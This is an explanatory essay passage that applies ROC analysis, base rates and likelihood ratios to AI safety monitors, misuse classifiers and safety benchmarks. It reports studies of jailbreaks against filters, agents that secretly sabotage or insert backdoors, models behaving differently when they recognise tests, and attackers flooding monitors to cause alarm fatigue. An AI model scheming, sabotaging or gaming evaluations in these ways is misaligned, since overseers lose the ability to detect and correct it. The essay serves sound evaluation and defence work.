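| Severe | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Serious | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Moderate | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| None | 25 | 75 | 0.33 |

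Raising the alarm only for "severe" gives a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Including "serious" gives 50% and 15%, and including "moderate" as well gives 75% and 25%. The convex hull follows the path of a string stretched over these points from the bottom-left corner of the plot to the top-right, and it passes above the middle point. A developer could therefore do better than the middle policy by tossing a coin for each model to choose between the strictest and most lenient policies, which would give a hit rate of 57.5% instead of 50% at the same false-alarm rate of 15%.

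Because the cost lines are straight, the best one always touches the hull at a corner (or along a whole edge, if there is a tie). A policy below the hull is therefore never the best choice, whatever the prior and the costs. Here the developer should pass everything if the likelihood-ratio threshold is above 8, raise an alarm only on "severe" if it is between 1.75 and 8, raise an alarm on "moderate" or worse if it is between 0.33 and 1.75, and hold everything back if it is below 0.33.

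A dent like this also suggests that the grades are in the wrong order, since "moderate" is stronger evidence of danger than "serious". If so, the developer can do better than the hull by raising the alarm for "severe" and "moderate" and passing "serious", which gives 65% hits and 15% false alarms. But the pattern comes from a few dozen models and could easily be chance, so the developer should check it on new cases first.

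### Capping the false alarms

A developer without a usable prior can instead cap the false-alarm rate and maximize the hit rate within that cap. Swets and colleagues suggest this goal when someone can say, for example, that a false-alarm rate of 10% is acceptable and anything higher is intolerable. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no policy within the cap has a higher hit rate than raising the alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a constant, chosen so that the false-alarm rate equals the cap. This result is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

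The proof uses the fact that a score's likelihood ratio is the hit rate it adds divided by the false-alarm rate it adds. Suppose someone replaces some of the scores on the alarm list with others that together produce no more false alarms than the ones removed. Every score they remove has a likelihood ratio above the constant, and every score they add has one at or below it, so the new scores produce fewer hits than the old ones did.

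Capping the false-alarm rate is practical because setting the cutoff requires only safe cases, which are much easier to collect than dangerous ones. A developer with scores from many safe models can cap the rate at 1% by putting the cutoff at the score that 1% of them exceed. The cap then holds for similar safe models even if the developer is wrong about how dangerous models score.

But the cap doesn't limit misses. In the worked example, a 1% cap puts the cutoff at 2.33, where the test catches only 37% of dangerous models and the expected cost is 50% higher than at the best cutoff. The cap also stays the same if dangerous models become ten times as common, although the best likelihood-ratio threshold then falls from 1.98 to 0.18. With a very good test, a cap can even lead to too many false alarms. If the separation were 5, a developer that used the full 1% would raise the alarm on some scores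 that are more than twice as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Each cap is optimal only for certain combinations of priors and error costs, so a developer still needs to consider both when choosing one.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) caps the false-alarm rate of a monitor that checks a language model's output as the model writes it. A second model, the verifier, repeatedly estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor raises the alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers run the monitor on examples labelled by people or other models. They choose the most sensitive threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate, after a correction for sample size, within the cap. With 99 safe examples and a cap of 5%, the correction allows four false alarms. A cap of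 0.1% requires at least 999 safe examples, because with fewer, the correction alone exceeds the cap.

This method keeps the false-alarm rate below the cap on average over possible samples. A stricter version keeps it below the cap with a chosen level of confidence, but catches fewer unsafe outputs. Both assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the outputs the monitor will check in use. Users trying to evade the monitor can break that assumption.

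The monitors generally kept to their false-alarm caps, but their hit rates varied widely. In one experiment, "unsafe" meant a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. With the cap at about 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of the wrong answers when it used a verifier trained to check mathematical reasoning, but only about half when it used the confidence of the model that wrote the answers. For harmful content, the hit rate was close to 100% on one data set, with a verifier trained for it, but stayed below 80% on another, with a general-purpose safety filter. An operator that reports only its false-alarm cap therefore tells the public very little about safety. Schirmer and colleagues also show how to cap the miss rate instead, but this requires labelled unsafe examples and produced many false alarms at low miss rates.

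### A misuse classifier in use

Anthropic has published rates for a filter that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that outside testers attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that got answers to all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

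Anthropic then revised the filter and tested it on 10,000 artificial attack prompts. The filter cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so it stopped about 95% of those that would have got past the model's own training. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with real users, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The 95% hit rate applies to a fixed set of attacks, and determined people can do better by trying repeatedly. In a public demonstration in February 2025, four participants had got past all eight questions by the end of the week.

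Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic, 87% below the earlier figure. That is 500 refusals per million harmless conversations instead of 3,800. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the 0.05% a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the filter flagged. Since dangerous requests are a tiny part of that traffic, the false-alarm rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%. How many of the flagged conversations were really dangerous depends on the base rate.

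A filter may refuse less only because its threshold is stricter, so a fair comparison of two filters has to hold the false-alarm rate fixed. Cunningham and colleagues did this in an intermediate experiment, setting two filters to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The older design judges questions and answers separately, while the new one reads them together. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design (0.019 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 against the new one (0.009 per thousand). This suggests that the new design has a higher ROC curve, at least near that false-alarm rate, though the two filters protected different models.

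The final system combines a first check that uses little compute with a stronger second one. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. Because the counts are small, the improvement over the old design is less certain than it appears from the rates. At the old rate, testers would have found three to four vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none if the attempts were independent. These rates also can't be compared with the 95% from 2025, because they count successful strategies per attempt by people who were adapting to the filter, while the 95% is the share of prompts on a fixed list that the filter stopped.

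## Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose a monitor checks the actions of AI agents one at a time. It raises an alarm on 90% of dangerous actions and on 1% of safe ones, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million actions, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 90 of them. But it also raises an alarm on 1% of the 999,900 safe actions, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, so the monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that are true) is about 0.9%.

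The base-rate fallacy mistakes the hit rate for the precision, which is the probability of danger given an alarm. In the example, this would mean believing that an alarm is 90% likely to be true. By Bayes' rule, precision equals the hit rate times the base rate, divided by the share of all cases that raise the alarm, so the hit rate and the precision are equal only if alarms are exactly as common as danger. Here alarms are about 100 times as common as danger, so the precision is about a hundredth of the hit rate.

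Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955) is the classic treatment, from clinical psychology. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, the two had noticed colleagues treating a diagnostic sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy. Many later experiments found the same neglect of base rates in hypothetical cases. In other experiments, people used base rates to some extent, but only when the experimenter supplied them, and then even irrelevant ones influenced their judgment.

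### How low the false-alarm rate has to be

The odds that an alarm is true are the prior odds of danger times the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Half the alarms are true when these odds equal 1, which requires

false-alarm rate = hit rate × prior odds of danger

When danger is rare, the prior odds are almost equal to the base rate, and a useful monitor has a hit rate close to 1. So the false-alarm rate has to fall to about the base rate before half the alarms are true. The table gives the precision of a monitor with a hit rate of 90%.

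| False-alarm rate | 1 in 100 dangerous | 1 in 1,000 dangerous | 1 in 10,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising the hit rate improves precision only slightly. If the monitor in the example caught every dangerous action, its precision would rise from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold instead would raise precision to 8%.

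A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms, but a weak test will miss nearly all dangerous actions by the time its alarms are reliable. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, a test with a separation d' of 2 needs such a high cutoff to make half its alarms true that it catches only about one dangerous action in 3,000. Catching a useful share of dangerous actions at that precision requires a better test.

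The same arithmetic applies to the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic reported for its misuse filter, which is 50 flags per 100,000 conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, at most one of those 50 flags, or 2%, can be correct.

### Spies, intruders and football fans

The US Department of Energy used polygraph tests to screen staff at its laboratories for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrated the problem of false alarms with an imaginary group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a more accurate test than the research supported.

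| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80% of spies) | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict (few false alarms) | 2 | 39 | 5% |

The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Meehl and Rosen had proposed that a test in such cases must produce more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. The polygraph fails this standard at either threshold, because declaring everyone loyal would be right 99.9% of the time. Meehl and Rosen added that reports on psychological tests virtually never gave the base rates needed to apply the standard.

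The accuracy figures may not have applied to screening. The National Research Council relied on 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, where the examinee knows exactly what the question refers to. Screening questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, are much vaguer. The committee concluded that the test was almost certainly less accurate in screening, and that spies might reduce its accuracy further because they have the strongest reason to learn how to beat it.

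The base rate is even lower for software that watches a computer network for intruders. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, which logs a million records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated from earlier data that each would affect ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are part of an intrusion. If the software detects every intrusion and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are true. If it detects 70% of intrusions, about 58% of its alarms are true. But if the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms are true, even if the software detects every intrusion.

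These examples use assumed numbers, but police in Cardiff got a similar result in practice. In 2017, they used face recognition to look for wanted people among about 170,000 football fans, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. The software flagged 2,470 people, and 2,297 of the flags were false. The false-alarm rate was only about 1.4%, but the precision was 7% because almost all the fans were innocent.

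### Monitors for AI agents

Researchers usually test monitors on data sets in which about half the cases are dangerous, so the precision they measure is far higher than an operator would see. Unusually, *PreAct-Bench* (2026) recalculates precision for a more realistic base rate. Its artificial records show agents carrying out tasks in five fields, including cybersecurity and politics. Each task has an ethical version and a version with a hidden unethical aim. The monitor is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict how the record will end.

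The benchmark assumes that 8% of cases are unethical. At that rate, if a monitor catches 90% of unethical cases and falsely flags 10% of the others, only 44% of its alarms are true. The researchers call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and at least 70% of its alarms are true. None of the seven models in their main comparison met both conditions. A few met them in individual fields, including GPT-5.4 on academic tasks.

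The recalculation changes which monitor looks best. On the balanced data, Gemma3-27B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on F1, which combines precision and hit rate (0.84 against 0.82). But at a base rate of 8%, only 35% of Gemma's alarms are true, while GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms. Gemma missed fewer of the unethical cases (14% against 31%), so an operator with a high enough K should still prefer it.

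*PreAct-Bench* concludes from F1 scores that models become worse monitors when they reason before answering. For at least one model, Qwen3-8B, the error rates support a different reading. With reasoning, its hit rate falls from 68% to about 56%, but its precision rises from 45% to 83% when 8% of cases are dangerous. These figures imply that its false-alarm rate falls from about 7% to 1%. At that base rate, the reasoning version has the lower expected cost if K, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, is below about 6. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, that limit rises to about 5,000.

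GPT-5.4's perfect precision was measured on a few hundred safe cases, too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 safe cases could plausibly still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, with GPT-5.4's hit rate and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 2% of alarms would be correct.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors for agents that secretly pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate, a danger the researchers expect to be rare. Each monitor is a language model that reads a record of an agent's messages and tool use, but not its private reasoning, and rates how suspicious it is from 1 to 10. The researchers chose the monitors' instructions using 2,000 artificial records, then tested the monitors on 7,500 records of agents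 working in real software environments. In half of these, the agent had received a secret harmful task, such as adding a backdoor, and an automatic check had confirmed that it succeeded.

Because too many false alarms would overwhelm the people who check them, Storf and colleagues ranked monitors only by the part of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is at most 20%. Their score is the average hit rate over that range, so guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best monitors from a simple search over instructions and models scored 0.853 and 0.866, and more elaborate optimization mostly did not improve on these scores.

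Selecting monitors this way is better than using the whole curve, but 20% is still far too high for rare danger. At that false-alarm rate, if one record in 1,000 showed scheming, at most 0.5% of alarms would be true. Such a monitor would have to operate at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and a high average over the range doesn't guarantee a good hit rate there. Measuring performance at such low rates also takes a lot of data. The test set has 3,750 safe records, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The ten-point scale also prevents an operator from setting a cutoff stricter than a score of 10.

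### From a balanced test set to real use

An operator can correct a classifier's probabilities for a new base rate without retraining it. The earlier example, in which 84% became 5%, follows a general formula:

corrected odds = odds from the classifier × (real prior odds / prior odds in the test set)

Suppose a classifier calibrated on a balanced test set gives an action a 0.99 probability of danger. The odds are 99 to 1, and because the prior odds in the test set were 1 to 1, the likelihood ratio is 99. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous in real use, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by 99 gives odds of 99 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 1%.

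After the correction, small differences between scores near 1 become large differences in the probability of danger. A score of 0.999 corresponds to a 9% probability, and a score of 0.9999 to 50%. Rounding scores to two decimal places therefore discards most of the information the operator needs. Checking that such high scores are calibrated requires many thousands of safe cases, for the same reason that very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure.

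The correction changes every score but keeps them in the same order, so the ROC curve stays the same. The operator can move the cutoff instead of correcting the scores. If K is 50 and one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the likelihood-ratio threshold is 9,999/50, or about 200. For a classifier calibrated to a balanced set, that threshold corresponds to a score of 0.995.

All this assumes that only the proportion of dangerous cases changes between testing and use, while the cases within each group stay similar. Test sets often violate this assumption. Every safe record in *PreAct-Bench* is paired with an unethical one that has the same surface task, whereas much of what agents do in practice looks nothing like misconduct. A monitor may therefore raise fewer false alarms in use than on the benchmark. Storf and colleagues dropped about half the runs with a secret task because the agent had failed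 at that task, so their hit rates don't cover failed attempts. An operator can check the false-alarm rate on a sample of its own traffic, since nearly all of it will be safe. The hit rate is harder to check because that requires real dangerous cases.

### Acting on an alarm that is probably false

An alarm can be worth acting on even when most alarms are false, and someone who has learned about the base-rate fallacy may overlook this. In the opening example, an alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.01% to 0.9%, and there are about 111 false alarms for each true one. Acting on an alarm therefore has the lower expected cost once K, the cost of a missed danger relative to that of a false alarm, exceeds about 111. If K is 50, the operator should let the action go ahead despite the alarm, but if K is 1,000, ignoring the alarm has nine times the expected cost of acting on it. Scientific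 American notes that fire alarms are mostly false too, but they cause little inconvenience and sometimes save lives.

Meehl and Rosen's standard leaves this out because it counts all mistakes equally, which means setting K to 1. With the polygraph figures, declaring everyone loyal has the lowest expected cost of the three policies if K is below about 20. The strict threshold is best if K is between about 20 and 260, and the lenient one is best above that. Someone who considers a missed spy 500 times as bad as a false accusation should therefore accept 1,598 false accusations to catch eight spies instead of two.

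K depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm that ends a loyal scientist's career does great harm. One that leads only to a discreet look at travel records does much less, so K is higher in that case. The National Research Council advised that if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never directly to action against the employee. It compared this with medicine, where doctors use imperfect screening tests because they can follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but no such test existed for the polygraph.

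Psychologists disagree about whether employers should reject a valid hiring test because most of its positive results are false. In *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting infrequent behavior"*, Martin and Terris accept this argument for rejecting a test in some situations but consider it generally inappropriate for personnel selection. Ben-Shakhar and Bar-Hillel dispute this. One reason to favour Martin and Terris's view is that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to turn people away with or without a test. The number of rejections is then fixed, so the test only has to choose better than the employer would without it.

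### Review capacity and alarm fatigue

An operator whose staff check alarms also has a fixed number to allocate. If the million actions in the opening example are one day's traffic and each alarm takes five minutes to check, the 10,089 alarms require about 840 hours of work, or 105 people working eight hours each. An operator with ten reviewers can check only 960 alarms. If they choose alarms at random, they will find about 9 of the 100 dangerous actions. If they check the 960 actions with the highest scores instead, they will find about 69, assuming that scores follow normal curves with equal spread. (Checking 960 actions at random, without the monitor, would find one dangerous action in about ten days.)

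The cost of a false alarm rises when reviewers are busy, because it then includes both the time spent on the alarm and whatever the reviewer would have found by checking something else. When reviewers are at capacity, the operator should raise the cutoff until the number of alarms matches the number they can check. If K justifies acting on many more alarms than that, the operator has a reason to hire more reviewers.

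The calculation also assumes that reviewers take the thousandth alarm as seriously as the first, which Axelsson doubts. In his example, a single security officer with other duties would see 100 false alarms a day at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and at most two real intrusions. He expects that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but he thinks studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggest that most would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. This evidence is indirect, and it predates AI monitors that explain their alarms, which could make false alarms quicker to dismiss.

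When false alarms tire reviewers, a stricter cutoff can help them catch more dangerous actions. Suppose reviewers who face 960 alarms a day, 93% of them false, overlook half of the true ones. They catch about 34 of the 100 dangerous actions. A stricter cutoff that produces 200 alarms a day would flag about 50 dangerous actions, and if reviewers recognised 90% of those, they would catch 45. The shares that reviewers overlook are assumptions here, but an operator can estimate them by planting known dangerous cases among the alarms.

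Attackers can also exploit the fatigue that false alarms cause. Axelsson cites old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Someone who wants to misuse an AI agent could similarly flood its monitor with harmless actions that look suspicious. But *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring all alarms makes the detection system useless.

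### Choosing the reference class

Precision depends on the base rate, which in turn depends on the population chosen, called the reference class. *PreAct-Bench* uses a base rate of 8%, the approximate share of malicious requests among users' messages to chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that this differs from the rate at which models themselves misbehave, but use it as the closest available proxy. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, Gemma's precision falls from 35% to about 0.06%.

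The base rate also depends on whether the monitor judges single actions or whole jobs. If an agent takes 200 actions per job and each bad job contains one dangerous action, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 actions is the same as 1 in 50 jobs. A monitor that reads whole jobs, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% per job, has a precision of about 65%, but it raises the alarm only after the job is finished. Axelsson expected base rates per record to fall over time because faster computers would log more activity without attracting proportionally more intruders. Similarly, the base rate per action may fall as AI agents do more routine work.

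A narrower reference class can make an alarm much more informative. Scientific American gives the example of a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever, whom a doctor should compare with other people who have those symptoms. The Energy Department's polygraph programme later shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Narrowing a programme raises the share of its alarms that are true only if danger is more common in the smaller group. If ten spies were all among 2,500 employees, 2% of those who failed at the lenient threshold would be spies, compared with 0.5% if spies were equally common everywhere. Someone who uses evidence to choose the reference class can't count it again as new evidence. For example, a developer that compares its model only with others that are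 good at hacking has already taken its hacking ability into account.

For a new kind of model, the base rate could come from all models released so far, models of similar ability, or earlier models from the same developer. The most relevant class is usually the smallest. If a developer can find 20 comparable models and none proved dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes between a base rate that someone must adopt as their probability and one that they may adopt, and allows for probabilities with no single value. A rate from 20 loosely similar models seems to be the second kind, so informed people can start from different priors.

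An average base rate can also hide differences between models. Suppose that one model in 100 takes a dangerous action 1% of the time and the others never do. If all the models are equally active, the overall base rate is 1 in 10,000, and the monitor in the opening example still has a precision of 0.9%. But once reviewers confirm a single dangerous action by one model, the base rate for that model is 1%, and the next alarm about it is 48% likely to be true. An operator that keeps using the overall base rate will wrongly dismiss that alarm.

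A base rate from past models may not apply to a new one, even if the sample is large. If "dangerous" means enabling untrained people to make a pathogen, early models may all have been safe because they knew too little biology, which is weak evidence about a model that knows much more. The recorded rate may also be too low because some dangerous cases were never discovered. Better training, on the other hand, could make the true rate for new models lower. A developer should therefore look at how the rate changed with ability and training methods, and treat the base rate for a model outside the range of past experience as much less certain than the historical average suggests.

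## How much evidence a passed or failed safety test carries

A test with two outcomes has two likelihood ratios:

likelihood ratio of an alarm = hit rate / false-alarm rate

likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

In the trial of 50 models, the likelihood ratios were 84/16, or 5.25, for an alarm and 16/84, or 0.19, for a clean result. An alarm therefore multiplied the odds of danger by 5.25, and a clean result divided them by 5.25. The two results were equally strong evidence only because the test missed dangerous models at the same rate as it flagged safe ones. The table shows two hypothetical tests whose error rates differ, for a model with a 10% prior probability of danger.

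| | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 20% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 100 | 2.45 |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 0.80 | 0.033 |
| Probability of danger after an alarm | 92% | 21% |
| Probability of danger after a clean result | 8.2% | 0.4% |

A narrow test might look for one blatant kind of sabotage that safe models almost never commit and most dangerous models don't commit either. Failing it is very strong evidence of danger, but passing it is only weak evidence of safety. A broad test might flag anything odd, which would catch most dangerous models but also many safe ones, so passing it is reassuring and failing it is only weak evidence of danger.

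The likelihood ratio of a clean result can't be lower than one minus the hit rate, so the hit rate is the first thing to check when judging how reassuring a pass is. For a clean result to divide the odds of danger by 20, the test must catch at least 95% of dangerous models, even if it never raises a false alarm. Similarly, the likelihood ratio of an alarm can't exceed one divided by the false-alarm rate.

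In the worked example, with a 1% prior and a K of 50, the developer would release the model untested, so a clean result would not change the decision. If the prior were 20%, the likelihood-ratio threshold would be 4/50, or 0.08. Passing the broad test would then justify release, but passing the narrow one would not.

### A benchmark run with no harmful answers

Many safety tests consist of a list of prompts, and the result is the number of harmful answers. Kaur calculates how much a run with no harmful answers is worth. Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful answers at a rate p_u and a safe one at a lower rate p_s. If the answers are independent, a clean run of n prompts has a likelihood ratio of

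[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of them on average and a safe model to 0.05%, a run with no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which lowers a 20% probability of danger only to 16%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio is 0.073, and the probability falls from 20% to 1.8%. A run with no harmful answers is stronger evidence in the second case because a dangerous model would give about five on average, compared with about half of one in the first.

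The likelihood-ratio threshold determines how many prompts the test needs. With even prior odds and a K of 100, a clean run must have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less.

| Harm rate if dangerous | Harm rate if safe | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 92,097 |

The harm rate affects these numbers much more than the prior or K does. Dividing the harm rates by ten requires ten times as many prompts, but the number of prompts depends on the prior and K only through a logarithm. In the first row, raising K from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of prompts from 915 to 1,372, while lowering the prior from 50% to 20% reduces it from 915 to 639. People who agree on the harm rate could therefore often agree on roughly how large a benchmark should be, even if they disagree about the prior.

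A K of 100 fits poorly with a "safe" model that is half as harmful as a dangerous one. If damage is proportional to the harm rate, releasing the safe model does half as much damage as releasing the dangerous one, so K can be as high as 100 only if the safe model is barely worth releasing. Such a large K makes more sense when safe models hardly ever give harmful answers, and then about half as many prompts are enough (459 for a harm rate of 1% and about 46,000 for 0.01%). This correction doesn't change Kaur's main conclusion that benchmarks of the usual size can provide good evidence about common harms but not about rare ones.

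A developer can also report a clean run as an upper limit on the model's harm rate, which doesn't require choosing two hypotheses to compare. If the harm rate is p, the probability of no harmful answers to n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the harm rate. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 520 prompts, the exact limit is 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

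The 0.57% limit means that a model with a higher harm rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. The probability that the harm rate is below the limit also depends on the prior, so it isn't necessarily 95%. A rate below the limit may still be unacceptable, since a model at 0.57% would give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million similar prompts.

### What a failure is worth

A run with some harmful answers can still be evidence of safety. The next table gives the likelihood ratio for different numbers of harmful answers to 520 prompts.

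| Harmful answers | 1% if dangerous, 0.5% if safe | 0.1% if dangerous, 0.05% if safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 6.18 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 12.4 |

At the higher rates, even a safe model would give two or three harmful answers on average, so seeing only one favours safety by almost 7 to 1. At the lower rates, a single harmful answer favours danger, though only by about 1.5 to 1. A developer that calls both results "one failure" hides which one is evidence of safety and which is evidence of danger.

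One failure is much stronger evidence if "dangerous" means that the model can produce a certain output at all, such as working instructions for a weapon. If testers reproduce the output with a procedure that gives a false positive 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 100. A clean run is weak evidence that the model can't produce the output, since it may do so too rarely for the output to appear in the test. Kaur warns against comparing this 100 with the 0.77 for a clean run, because the two figures concern different questions.

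All these likelihood ratios hold outside the test only if the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. That sample came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

### Discrimination matters more than attack success

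Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails, often with skilled people who adapt to the model's answers. The formula for a clean run also covers these attacks if p_u is the probability that an attack succeeds against a dangerous model and p_s is the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. The table uses Kaur's illustrative figures, which don't come from any real procedure. A campaign is one complete attempt by a tester or team.

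| Attacks, none successful | Success against dangerous models | Success against safe models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 0.13 |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 |

In the first row, one failed attack campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. A benchmark with harm rates of 0.1% for dangerous models and 0.05% for safe ones would need about 4,400 harmless answers to reduce the odds as much. In the last row, a failed campaign provides no evidence because it is equally likely with a dangerous model and a safe one. All three procedures have a 90% attack success rate against dangerous models, so that rate alone doesn't determine how much evidence a clean result provides.

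If a tester tries 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer, the prompts count as one campaign, not 100 independent trials. An independent repeat requires a different tester to start from the beginning, and even then both campaigns may miss the same failures.

Testers can estimate how often a test detects dangerous models by running it on positive controls, which are models known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such models, but that almost none publish how often their tests detect the ability.

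### Measuring hit rates without real cases

A positive control is fairly easy to make for dangerous knowledge. For example, a developer can take a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse and check whether the test detects the dangerous knowledge in it. A positive control for hidden goals is harder to make because there are few undisputed natural cases. Researchers therefore train stand-in models, often called model organisms, to misbehave in a known way.

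A stand-in for a dangerous model may show only harmless behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints (notes in a program about what kind of data it expects) more often in settings that looked like tests. Type hints are easy to count, so the researchers could see when a model changed its behaviour. But a monitor that detects such a change might still miss an agent that hides something harmful, so its hit rate on the stand-in may not apply to a real case.

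Estimating a high hit rate also takes many stand-ins. By the exact version of the rule of three, a test must catch 59 out of 59 before the 95% upper limit on its miss rate falls to 5%, and 299 out of 299 before it falls to 1%. If all 59 models were made by the same training method, they are effectively a much smaller sample, because they may all be easy to catch for the same reason.

For a decision based on expected cost, the relevant figure is the average miss rate given everything the developer is unsure about, which includes whether the stand-ins are realistic. Suppose a test misses 3% of stand-ins and never raises a false alarm. If the stand-ins were certainly realistic, a clean result would divide the odds of danger by 33. But if there is a 20% chance that they are unrealistic, and that the test would then miss half of the real cases, the average miss rate is

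0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50% = 12.4%

A clean result now divides the odds that the system is dangerous by only 8. Testing more stand-ins of the same kind would help little, because most of the 12.4% comes from doubt about whether they are realistic.

Researchers may also disagree about which cases are dangerous. If an agent writes code with a security hole, nobody can tell from the code alone whether it was sabotage or a mistake. Researchers who edit a stand-in's records until a monitor misses them may remove the statements that showed its intent, so that human judges would no longer agree that the records are dangerous. The apparent misses are then weak evidence about how well the monitor works. A criterion based on consequences, such as whether vulnerable code reached a live system, is easier to apply than one based on intentions.

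A detector can also have a high hit rate for one behaviour and miss a related one. For example, a detector of secret sabotage should not flag a model that openly objects to a harmful plan. Researchers who use it to measure how often models react to harmful plans will miss these objections and underestimate the rate. Reading a sample of the records by hand can reveal such errors before they distort the measured rates.

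Automatic graders can produce false alarms too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. A language model flagged some of the records as sabotage. The researchers read a subset of the flagged records, and every one they read was a false alarm. Because they had no confirmed sabotage, they could not tune the grader well or estimate what share of real sabotage it would catch.

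A measured hit rate can also go out of date when a developer retrains its model. If the developer trains away the failures that a test found and then runs the test again, a dangerous model may pass because it learned to handle the test's prompts. That pass is weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first run would have been. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping a set of test prompts that it never uses for training.

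### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often tell a test from real use, and they might behave better in the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured only how well models can tell the two apart. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models questions such as whether a conversation had been an evaluation. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

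These figures measure what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what models recognise unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. The figures don't measure whether a model acts on what it recognises. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

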